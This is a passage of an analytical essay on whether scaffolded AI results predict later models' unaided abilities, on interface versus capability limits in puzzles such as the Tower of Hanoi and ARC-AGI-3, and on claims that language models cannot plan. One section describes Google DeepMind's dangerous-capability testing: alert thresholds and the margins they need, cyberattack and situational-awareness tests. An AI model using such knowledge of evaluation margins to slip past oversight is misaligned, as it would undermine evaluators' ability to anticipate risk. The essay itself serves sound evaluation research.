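The olympiad row is a weak test of the prediction, even though it appears to show a one-year lag. AlphaProof was a specially trained prover that searched for proofs in Lean. With AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems in 2024, after people had translated them into formal language. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in ordinary language. Doshi credits Google's result to variants of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so Google had replaced one kind of search with another. The problems also differed between the two years.

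Go gives a clear failure at a two-year deadline, because AlphaGo Zero's network alone still finished just behind AlphaGo Fan with search.

A scaffold's failure can mislead forecasters as much as its success can. A forecaster who relied on AutoGPT's poor results in 2023 would have concluded that autonomous agents were far away, but Claude Code made a similar loop useful two years later.

### Why a scaffold might be ahead

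A scaffold like Greenblatt's or Land's uses more computation on each question to find answers that the model can already produce but rarely does. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes such answers more common on the first attempt. The score with many samples and a good checker is therefore a reasonable guess at how well the same model could score in one attempt after training. Training may fall short of that level, or go beyond it if the model learns something new. On one puzzle about shapes like spaceships, none of Land's 29 candidates was correct, so better judging could not have helped.

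Developers can also train the next model on the results of successful searches, using expert iteration as AlphaGo Zero did. If they do most of this searching privately, outsiders will see the later model without having seen the scaffolded system that preceded it, and public scaffolds will give less warning than private ones of what the next model can do.

Expert iteration needs a reliable way to recognise a good answer, so a scaffold's lead should be a better guide to what the next models do alone in mathematics and programming than in work that is hard to check, such as writing a business plan. Too few of the cases in the table involve hard-to-check work to show this.

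### Converting a scaffold into training compute

Davidson and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure that could turn a scaffold's gain into an expected lag. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold. If S(C) is the score of a plain model trained with compute C, and S_A(C) is its score in scaffold A, the gain k satisfies

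S(kC) = S_A(C)

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues found that some improvements made after pre-training raised performance as much as 10 to 100 times more pre-training compute would. LATS, a scaffold that has an agent search a tree of possible actions, helped as much as about 10 times more compute.

If the training compute of leading models grows by a factor r each year, and nothing else changes, the lag in years is

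L = ln k / ln r

If r is 4, a value used here only for illustration, a gain of 10 gives a lag of about 1.7 years and a gain of 100 gives 3.3 years. The ARC-AGI-2 lags were far shorter. Gemini 3.1 Pro was released about ten weeks after TechTalks' account of Poetiq's result. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of only 1.3 in ten weeks.

Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so more pre-training is unlikely to explain the jump from 31% to 77%. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro first impressions* reports Google saying that the model builds on lessons from the Deep Think series, and infers that reinforcement learning played a central role. Post-training can improve some abilities much faster than compute grows, so a lag calculated from compute growth could falsely reassure evaluators.

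Snell and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning instead of a scaffold to predict what later models could do. On some benchmarks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, and then improve quickly. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the task lowers this scale, and that more training examples lower it further. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and extrapolated to the scale at which a model would succeed without the fine-tuning. In some cases, this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times the compute could do the task.

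This test is better controlled than the ARC-AGI comparisons because it fixes a numerical prediction and varies one factor at a time. However, if compute grows fourfold each year, a prediction across a fourfold increase gives only one year's warning, and the method does not account for new kinds of post-training.

### Do the short lags mean much?

Most of the short lags come from one benchmark family, where a public leaderboard records scaffolds and plain models side by side. Scaffolds whose lead lasted for years, or that never had a lead, are less likely to appear in a table like this one. Go is in the table because Silver and colleagues happened to test the network without search. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of scaffolds made before anyone knew what later models would score.

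Fast progress also makes the prediction likely to come true. The best plain scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 8.6% to 31%, then to about 54% and 77%, in less than a year. Models would have passed almost any target below 77% within months, whether or not a scaffold had reached it first. Someone who ignored scaffolds and extended the trend in plain scores would also have expected models to pass 54% soon. Scaffold results are useful only if they improve on that forecast, for example by showing which puzzles the next model will solve or which benchmark scores will rise fastest. The published scores don't show whether scaffold results can improve on it.

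Better base models can raise both scores. Land developed his method on earlier models, then built the final system with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December 2025. Sixteen days is too short for Google to have read Land's paper, trained a model on the idea and released it. His system and Gemini 3.1 Pro both benefited from rapid improvement in base models, and his result need not have contributed to Gemini's.

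ARC-AGI attracted unusual effort. By late 2024, at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding each were trying to solve it, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), and in 2025 four leading AI companies reported scores on it when they released models. Poetiq told critics that its solver was specialised for ARC, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, but the company says the system that produced the solver is general. Models and scaffolds may improve together only on well-known tests.

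Contamination, where the training data includes test material or something very like it, could shorten the lags further. ARC Prize sends puzzles to models as grids of digits, with a prompt that doesn't mention ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colours. ARC Prize (2025) concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model's training and believes this is helping models, by an unknown amount. The semi-private test puzzles have also passed through commercial APIs, so some may have leaked.

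This doesn't rule out real progress, because knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a new puzzle, and a contaminated model would also do better inside a scaffold. But if each new model has seen more ARC-like puzzles than the last, plain scores will catch up with old scaffolded scores faster than they would on unfamiliar tasks. The six-month and sixteen-day lags are best treated as examples of how short a lag can be, not as typical values.

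### Scaffolds as early warning

Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities have reason to test models with strong scaffolds even if the results only roughly predict what later models do alone. Users will build scaffolds after a release, so testing a model without one can understate what it lets them do. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running each model in several scaffolds and taking the best result when the aim is to find its maximum ability.

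Google DeepMind's safety testing combines this with a margin. For each type of severe risk, the company defines a critical capability level and sets an alert threshold below it. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay under the critical level. It tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a large jump. Most of these tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro used Deep Think, so they measured the model with extra search.

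The model card does not give the margin a number. The margin has to be large enough to cover the next model together with its scaffold, and ARC-AGI-2 shows how demanding that can be:

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Margin needed to cover 84.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31.1% | 53.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | 30.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 with Deep Think, February 2026 | 84.6% | – |

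ARC-AGI-2 does not measure a dangerous ability, but if it did, an evaluator in December 2025 would have needed a margin of over 30 points even after testing with the best scaffold, because the scaffold's gain was less than half of the rise in scores.

The right margin differs greatly between abilities. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ARC-AGI-2 score more than doubled, while the score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times a human reference. Gemini 3.1 Pro also succeeded almost every time on three tests of a model's awareness of its own situation that no earlier model had solved consistently. A margin based on the average rise would have been too small to predict that last change.

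Extra search can also fail to warn of a later model's gains. In Google DeepMind's tests of cyberattack skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor, but Deep Think added nothing even with a great deal of computation, and did considerably worse once the tests accounted for its cost. If an evaluator had found that a scaffold did not help the previous model, they could not have concluded that the next model would be no better. A high scaffolded score is a good reason to prepare for a later model that can do the task unaided, but a low score may only mean that the scaffold did not suit the task.

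## How can a limit of the model be told from a limit of its interface?

A model's failure on a test is a capability limit if it remains when the same model has a suitable way to receive the task, work on it and return an answer. It is a delivery limit if the interface causes it, for example by capping output or providing no way to run code. The ten-token cap in the multiplication test by Bolton and colleagues could cause a delivery limit.

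To tell a limit of the model from a limit of its interface, a tester can keep the weights fixed, change one feature of the interface and rerun the same tasks. If the failure disappears, that feature was probably the obstacle. If it remains, the tester has ruled out one explanation, but another feature could still be responsible. The evidence for a limit of the model grows with each suitable interface that fails to help.

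The opposite error is to change the interface so much that it does the task for the model. Suppose a tester gives a model a tool called "solve_puzzle", and the model calls it. The success shows that the model can recognise the puzzle and use a tool, but gives little evidence about whether it could solve the puzzle without the tool.

| Feature | A fair change | How the change could do the task |
|---|---|---|
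| Output length | Raise the cap, or accept the answer in parts | The software divides the problem into trivial pieces |
| Answer format | Accept a different notation | The new format leaves out the work being tested |
| Code execution | Provide a general interpreter | A library already contains the solution |
| Stored state | Let the model keep its own notes | The software works out the state or the next step |

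One way to check how much of a model's success is due to its interface is to put a much weaker model in the same interface. If the weaker model succeeds too, the interface probably accounts for most of the success.

### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), started a public argument about this distinction. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

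To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top. The shortest solution therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each added disk roughly doubles that number. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was almost perfect with five disks, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight. Other models' accuracy also collapsed, at slightly different sizes. As the puzzles approached that point, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

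*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that Apple's experiment measured limits on output. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. Apple had allowed 64,000 tokens per response, including the reasoning.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
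| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

With 13 or more disks, the model was certain to fail whatever its ability. The Apple team has since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. But Lawsen acknowledges that the output cap can't explain a collapse at eight disks. He suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. *Lost in Context*, a 2026 paper, uses Hanoi puzzles to study "context anxiety", the same kind of behaviour Anthropic found in Sonnet 4.5.

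Stopping early could explain why a model's list of moves is too short, but not why it contains an illegal move near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake in a ten-disk puzzle usually came within about 100 moves, a tenth of the way through. To test whether random sampling was causing the errors, they also set DeepSeek-R1 to choose its most likely token every time. It collapsed at eight disks, where it had still solved 18.2% of puzzles with sampling.

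### Shorter answers and programs

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) shortened each answer by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks and asking for only the next few moves, then repeating this from the new position. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so a cap on the length of each answer was not the main obstacle.

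But shorter answers don't stop errors from accumulating. If a model gives five moves at a time, an eight-disk puzzle takes 51 requests. Even with a 95% chance of answering each request correctly, it would complete the puzzle only about 7% of the time.

The same study had two copies of the model take turns and work out the current position from each other's moves. This setup did worse, and the models began to have trouble at four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. A new interface can therefore add a difficulty as well as remove one.

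Lawsen changed the answer format instead, asking several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. This is good evidence that the models knew the method but weak evidence that they could carry it out, because a computer running the program would generate all 32,767 moves. The Hanoi program is also a standard exercise, so a model could have learned it from many examples.

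Shojaee and colleagues make a similar objection to letting models use tools. They compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to assess the student's understanding. In their experiments, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the Hanoi algorithm. Together with Lawsen's result, this suggests that the models mainly had trouble following the procedure accurately for hundreds of steps, rather than finding it.

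### The impossible river crossings

In another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The original experiments included such cases and wrongly counted them as failures.

The Apple team now considers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and argues that its conclusion still holds because most models failed with three pairs, which requires only 11 crossings. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, the model had little trouble with most of them, including 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hardest cases for it were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

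The large puzzle is easy because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, so nobody is separated from their own agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings, about as many steps as some Hanoi puzzles that the models failed. Long answers were therefore not a problem in themselves. In Hanoi, the model also has to keep track of a changing arrangement of disks, which makes a long list of moves harder to get right.

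### Does a sudden collapse mean that reasoning has failed?

Newer models also collapse on hard enough puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, one of which was Hanoi. Accuracy was high on easy puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

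Utsho and colleagues propose that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, while an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of this, because even a constant error rate per move produces a collapse. Each added disk doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of a perfect answer. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disk.

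Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors at a constant rate don't fit real results well. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier tokens, build up until one pushes the model to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are standard functions. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

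a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If c is the number of moves and r is 0.0001, a value invented for illustration, accuracy is almost 100% for five disks, 92% for six, 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 1% for ten. This closely resembles the reported collapse, even though the model uses the same method for five disks as for ten.

The researchers tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted well in many cases, deviated in some and failed completely in one. Accumulated error is therefore a plausible explanation for the Hanoi results, though a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves.

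The Apple experiments therefore support a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. The models tested in 2025 could not reliably write out hundreds of Hanoi moves, even when they had enough tokens and knew the algorithm. This was a real limit on what they could do in text, but it does not show that they lacked a general method. The failures on very large Hanoi puzzles and impossible river crossings show nothing about the models.

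A cleaner experiment would keep the method fixed and vary only what the model has to remember. *LEAD* (2026) uses a design like this for Hanoi and another puzzle. The prompt always explains the best strategy. The model works through the puzzle in one context, restarts from the current position, or gets only the current position and makes one move at a time. The one-move version greatly reduces the burden of a long context, but the software stores every intermediate position. Success there would show that the model can apply the strategy to a given position, but not that it can manage the whole puzzle.

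### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Stored state made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Neither harness lets Astra run code. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

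| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from runs at different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. On the games that Astra solved in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, so the higher scores did not come from extra computation.

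OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

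Both comparisons change two features at once, so they don't show how much each one contributed. Without reasoning, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to lose, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points, so better handling of the visible history probably mattered too.

Most of Astra's failures in the Standard harness were delivery limits by the test above, because the same model succeeded when it could keep more of its own work. The adapter, as described, contains no solutions and nothing else specific to the games. But Astra has not absorbed the adapter's function. The adapter's settings added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra at maximum effort, although the two comparisons used different sets of games.

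### What the two scores mean

ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to succeed in it. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model works with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached general human-level ability.

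OpenAI argues that the adapter's settings give the more realistic result, because it trains its models with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Its launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but its argument has some merit, because removing something a model has learned to rely on can make the model look less capable than it is in ordinary use.

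The technology news site TNW disagrees in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It attributes the 99.9% score to an assembled system and points out that many reports compared that score with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW also contrasts the system that got the high score with the model OpenAI sells. That contrast is less convincing because, as the article says, any developer can use the adapter's features through OpenAI's API.

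Another argument for the adapter applies when models are compared with people. Human players remember what they worked out a few moves earlier, and a harness that discards a model's reasoning takes much of that ability away from the model. In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could run programs, and it built map readers, planners and search tools for individual games. ARC Prize applies similar logic to those results, treating them as the combined performance of the model and its tools because the human players had no code interpreter.

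### Where is the bare model?

Neither harness tests a strictly bare model, since playing a game requires software to send each new screen and carry out each action. Testers must still decide how much of the past the model should receive. With the same weights, they could supply only the current screen, the model's notes, the full visible history, or that history together with the model's private reasoning.

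OpenAI's API makes the setup harder to specify. For GPT-5.6, a developer can send the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers then restore the earlier reasoning. The setup then looks like a plain call to a model, as it does when a provider runs a calculator on its own servers. Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning, so they can't copy it into a different harness or check exactly what the model received.

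Switching off these features doesn't necessarily give a truer picture of the model, because OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning. Reports of scores from such a service should therefore include the API settings as well as the model's name.

### Does a code interpreter change the verdict?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised purely neural approaches to AI, argues that language models' reliance on code interpreters vindicates hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs that apply explicit rules exactly. A language model that solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program and having an interpreter run it uses both, so on this view its success supports the case against relying on neural networks alone.

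But this argument is about how the system is built, not what it can do. Someone who needs the 32,767 moves for a 15-disk puzzle gets them whether a network writes them out or an interpreter prints them. The interpreter's role is a good reason to reject the claim that neural networks alone solved the puzzle, but the system as a whole still solved it.

Both positions can be right. The Hanoi results support Marcus's view that exact execution is valuable for long tasks, but the model still has to understand the request and write a suitable program. Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 complicate the division between neural and symbolic systems. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, and used it to plan in text, without an interpreter. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic models of the games. They suggest that symbols can be useful even when only a neural network manipulates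 them.

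## What does absorption imply for claims that language models cannot do something?

A claim such as "language models can't plan" turns the failure of some models into a fact about a whole technology. Anyone who wants to check it needs four details that the claim leaves out:

- the system, which could be a bare model, a model in a scaffold or a service with its own tools
- the generation of models
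- the budget, in tokens, attempts, time or money
- the tasks, including their size and wording

*On Planning Through LLMs* (Chiari, Putelli and colleagues) notes that even planning studies with the same basic set-up differ significantly in the models they use and the information they provide. A claim that omits these details can also go out of date unnoticed. In October 2026, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi) cited an earlier finding that "frontier models" solve fewer than 3% of standard planning problems. But the May 2026 revision of *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, first published in 2025) had already reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 difficult planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program in the study.

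### Theorems, measurements and forecasts

A theorem about an architecture holds whatever developers do, provided its assumptions are met. For example, Gai and colleagues' theorem about searching graphs covers only very short traces, so a model that succeeds by writing a long one doesn't refute it.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives another limit, a ceiling on how reliably any model can do a task. The ceiling depends on how uncertain the right output is given the input. If a user picks a number from 1 to 10 at random and asks a model to guess it, the model can't be right more than 10% of the time. A scaffold that lets the model ask the user for a hint can raise the ceiling, because the hint changes the input.

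A measurement records what particular weights did under particular conditions. A better model doesn't make the measurement wrong, but it may no longer describe the models people use. A forecast about a paradigm also covers models that haven't been built yet. *A Bear Case*, for example, predicts that no known way of improving AI will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Past absorption can't refute such a forecast, but it is a reason to be careful about basing one on the failures of current models.

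### The case against planning

The claim that language models cannot plan is useful to follow across model generations, because a group of sceptics at Arizona State University has tested new models on the same problems since 2022. A classical planning problem specifies a starting state, a goal and the available actions, including what each action requires and what it changes. In Blocksworld, for example, the planner can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The planner has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

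Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 34.3%. It solved only 4.3% when the actions and conditions had misleading names. Names make no difference to a conventional planning program, so *PlanBench* (2022), which describes the test suite, attributes GPT-4's successes mainly to pattern matching.

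The researchers also tried to teach GPT-3 to plan by fine-tuning it on Blocksworld problems with correct plans. It then solved 122 of the 600 problems, about 20%. Someone judging by this attempt alone would have concluded that training could not teach a language model to plan.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) made the general claim that language models can't plan in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that a model takes the same time to produce each token, so it answers yes or no to a very hard logical question as quickly as to an easy one, and therefore can't be working the answer out. This is persuasive for one-token answers, but not for a model that has learned to write more tokens when a problem is harder. They set chain-of-thought methods aside in a footnote, as a change to the original prompt or training.

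Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, is a scaffold that works like this:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A set of outside critics checks it. One might test whether every action is possible, while others check different requirements.
3. If the plan fails, the scaffold puts the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.
4. The scaffold releases a plan only when it passes.

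The critics ensure that any released plan meets the requirements they can check exactly, but the system can still fail if the model never proposes a good plan. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't plan, but they also say that verified plans would make better training data, which comes close to describing how to teach models to plan.

### What changed with o1

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported results for o1-preview in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* about a week after OpenAI released the model in September 2024. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each system solved without a worked example. Llama 3.1 405B was the best of the ordinary language models on Blocksworld.

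| System | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 600 | 600 |

The improvement had limits. o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. It recognised 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible, and wrote a full but useless plan for 54. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, at almost no cost.

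Valmeekam and colleagues call o1 a "large reasoning model" and consider it fundamentally different from earlier language models. If o1 doesn't count as a language model, its results don't refute the claim that "LLMs can't plan", but the claim also doesn't cover the reasoning models that developers have since made standard.

These results only partly meet the test for absorption. An LLM-Modulo system had earlier solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems, and o1-preview solved 97.8% of the full set without a verifier. But that score left almost no room for a verifier to improve it. A better test would add a verifier on the longer problems, where o1-preview usually failed.

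### Frontier models against a classical planner

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models on several kinds of problems. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, averaged 63.4%, which the paper does not treat as robust.

Corrêa and colleagues then tested models on 360 much harder tasks of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. The tasks were newly generated, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. The baseline was LAMA, a strong conventional planner, which had one processor core and up to 30 minutes per task. The table shows the number of tasks solved in the original 2025 study.

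| System | Original names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks in total but did well in different domains. In a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. In another, about coordinating planetary rovers, GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA solved 34. The language models also wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps.

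In the 2026 revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks with disguised names, only 14 fewer than with the original names. However, unfamiliar names can still lower success rates. Debnath and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names in small Blocksworld problems without changing the shortest solutions. The language model they tested fell from a 67.5% success rate with the original names to 40.0% with every name replaced, as it wrote more malformed or impossible actions.

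By 2026, some parts of the original claim had fallen and others had held:

| Part of the claim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models alone can't reliably solve small Blocksworld problems | Fell with o1-preview |
| Models can't compete with conventional planners on hard tasks | Fell on the total score, though planners led in most domains in the 2025 comparison |
| Models depend on familiar names | Much weaker for the best models, but not gone |
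| Models can't guarantee that a plan is valid | Holds |
| Models cost far more to run than conventional planners | Holds |

The tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so the results don't show that models can find the shortest one. They relied on VAL to reject invalid ones. Models have become much better at proposing plans, but they still need an outside check, as Kambhampati and colleagues said.

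Researchers are also still developing systems in which the model translates a problem into a formal language and a conventional planner solves it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such translations. These systems are meant to produce plans that are easy to verify and to handle larger problems, but *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) found that they don't always do so.

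### The argument from absorption

The history of planning suggests a general argument against limit claims:

1. A model fails at a task alone but succeeds with a scaffold.
2. The scaffold supplies a function that a model could perform by generating text.
3. Developers have trained many functions of this sort into later models.
4. They can also train this one, because they have a reliable way to recognise success.
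5. A later model will therefore probably do the task without the scaffold.
6. The first model's failure is therefore weak evidence of a limit on language models in general.

Premise 2 requires that a model could do the job by generating text, which excludes permissions and independent checks. In planning, a model can search for a plan in its reasoning trace, but the guarantee that the plan is correct has to come from outside the model.

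Classical planning easily meets the need for a reliable way to recognise success (premise 4), because VAL can check any plan. Many other tasks have no such check, and the record of past absorption (premise 3) is weaker evidence about them.

Even if all four premises are true, the prediction in step 5 is only probable and has no date. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on plans failed, and the models that later succeeded differed in many ways. The conclusion also doesn't imply that language models have no limits, and it doesn't apply to a task that a model fails in every suitable scaffold.

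### Three replies from sceptics

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, argues that training on similar tasks can give a system great skill without the ability to adapt to new ones. For example, *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) fine-tuned a language model to plan, then disguised Blocksworld by calling the blocks "objects" and using "attack" to mean picking one up. The model tended to use the actions it had learned instead of the new names.

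This shows that absorption can produce a narrow skill, but not that it always does. Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell only slightly with random names, which is evidence of a broader skill. But changing the names leaves the underlying problem the same, so a stronger test would use a kind of planning problem that its developers had not trained it on.

Sceptics can also fairly object that "the next model will do it" is unfalsifiable without a deadline. But a sceptic can make the claim that language models cannot do something equally hard to test, by deciding that each model that succeeds is no longer a language model. Both sides need to specify in advance which systems count as language models.

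Another objection is that people remember the limit claims that failed and forget the ones that held. The planning example avoids part of this problem, because sceptics chose the Blocksworld test before anyone knew how later models would do, and kept using it. But it is only one example, and it became well known partly because the scores changed so much. As with scaffolds and their lags, estimating the failure rate fairly would require a list of claims drawn up in advance.

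### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more general argument that language models are "doomed" because they are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token from the tokens before it. On a slide quoted by PPC Land, he supposes that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

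P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The chance that an answer is correct falls to one half at about 0.69/e tokens, where e is the error rate per token. That is about 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 693 at 0.1%, which is still far shorter than many current reasoning traces.

The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that the formula is less accurate when errors are not independent, and cites evidence that error rates can fall partway through an answer.

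Recovery changes the result most. Suppose that at each step a model on the right track leaves it with probability e, and a model off the track returns with probability r. If pₙ is the probability of being on track after n steps, then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₙ + r(1 − pₙ)

Over time, this settles at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. The table uses invented rates of 1% for errors and 10% for recovery, and assumes the model starts on track.

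| Steps | On track, without recovery | On track, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |

Miranda proposes testing whether a model that includes recovery from mistakes fits real systems better, especially those with a verifier, but gives no results. Recovery also helps only if the language model can fix the mistake before its output is final. A reasoning model can correct a calculation before answering, but one illegal move in a final Tower of Hanoi solution makes the whole solution wrong.

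Dropping the assumption of independence can also make matters worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which earlier mistakes raise the chance of later ones. If the initial error rate is q and each past error adds to the risk in proportion to c, the rate at step t is approximately

q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q at 0.1% and c at 0.01, the rate is about ten times higher by step 232. The formula is an untested approximation, but the effect is plausible. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that after a model writes something wrong, it may continue as though wrong output were part of the task.

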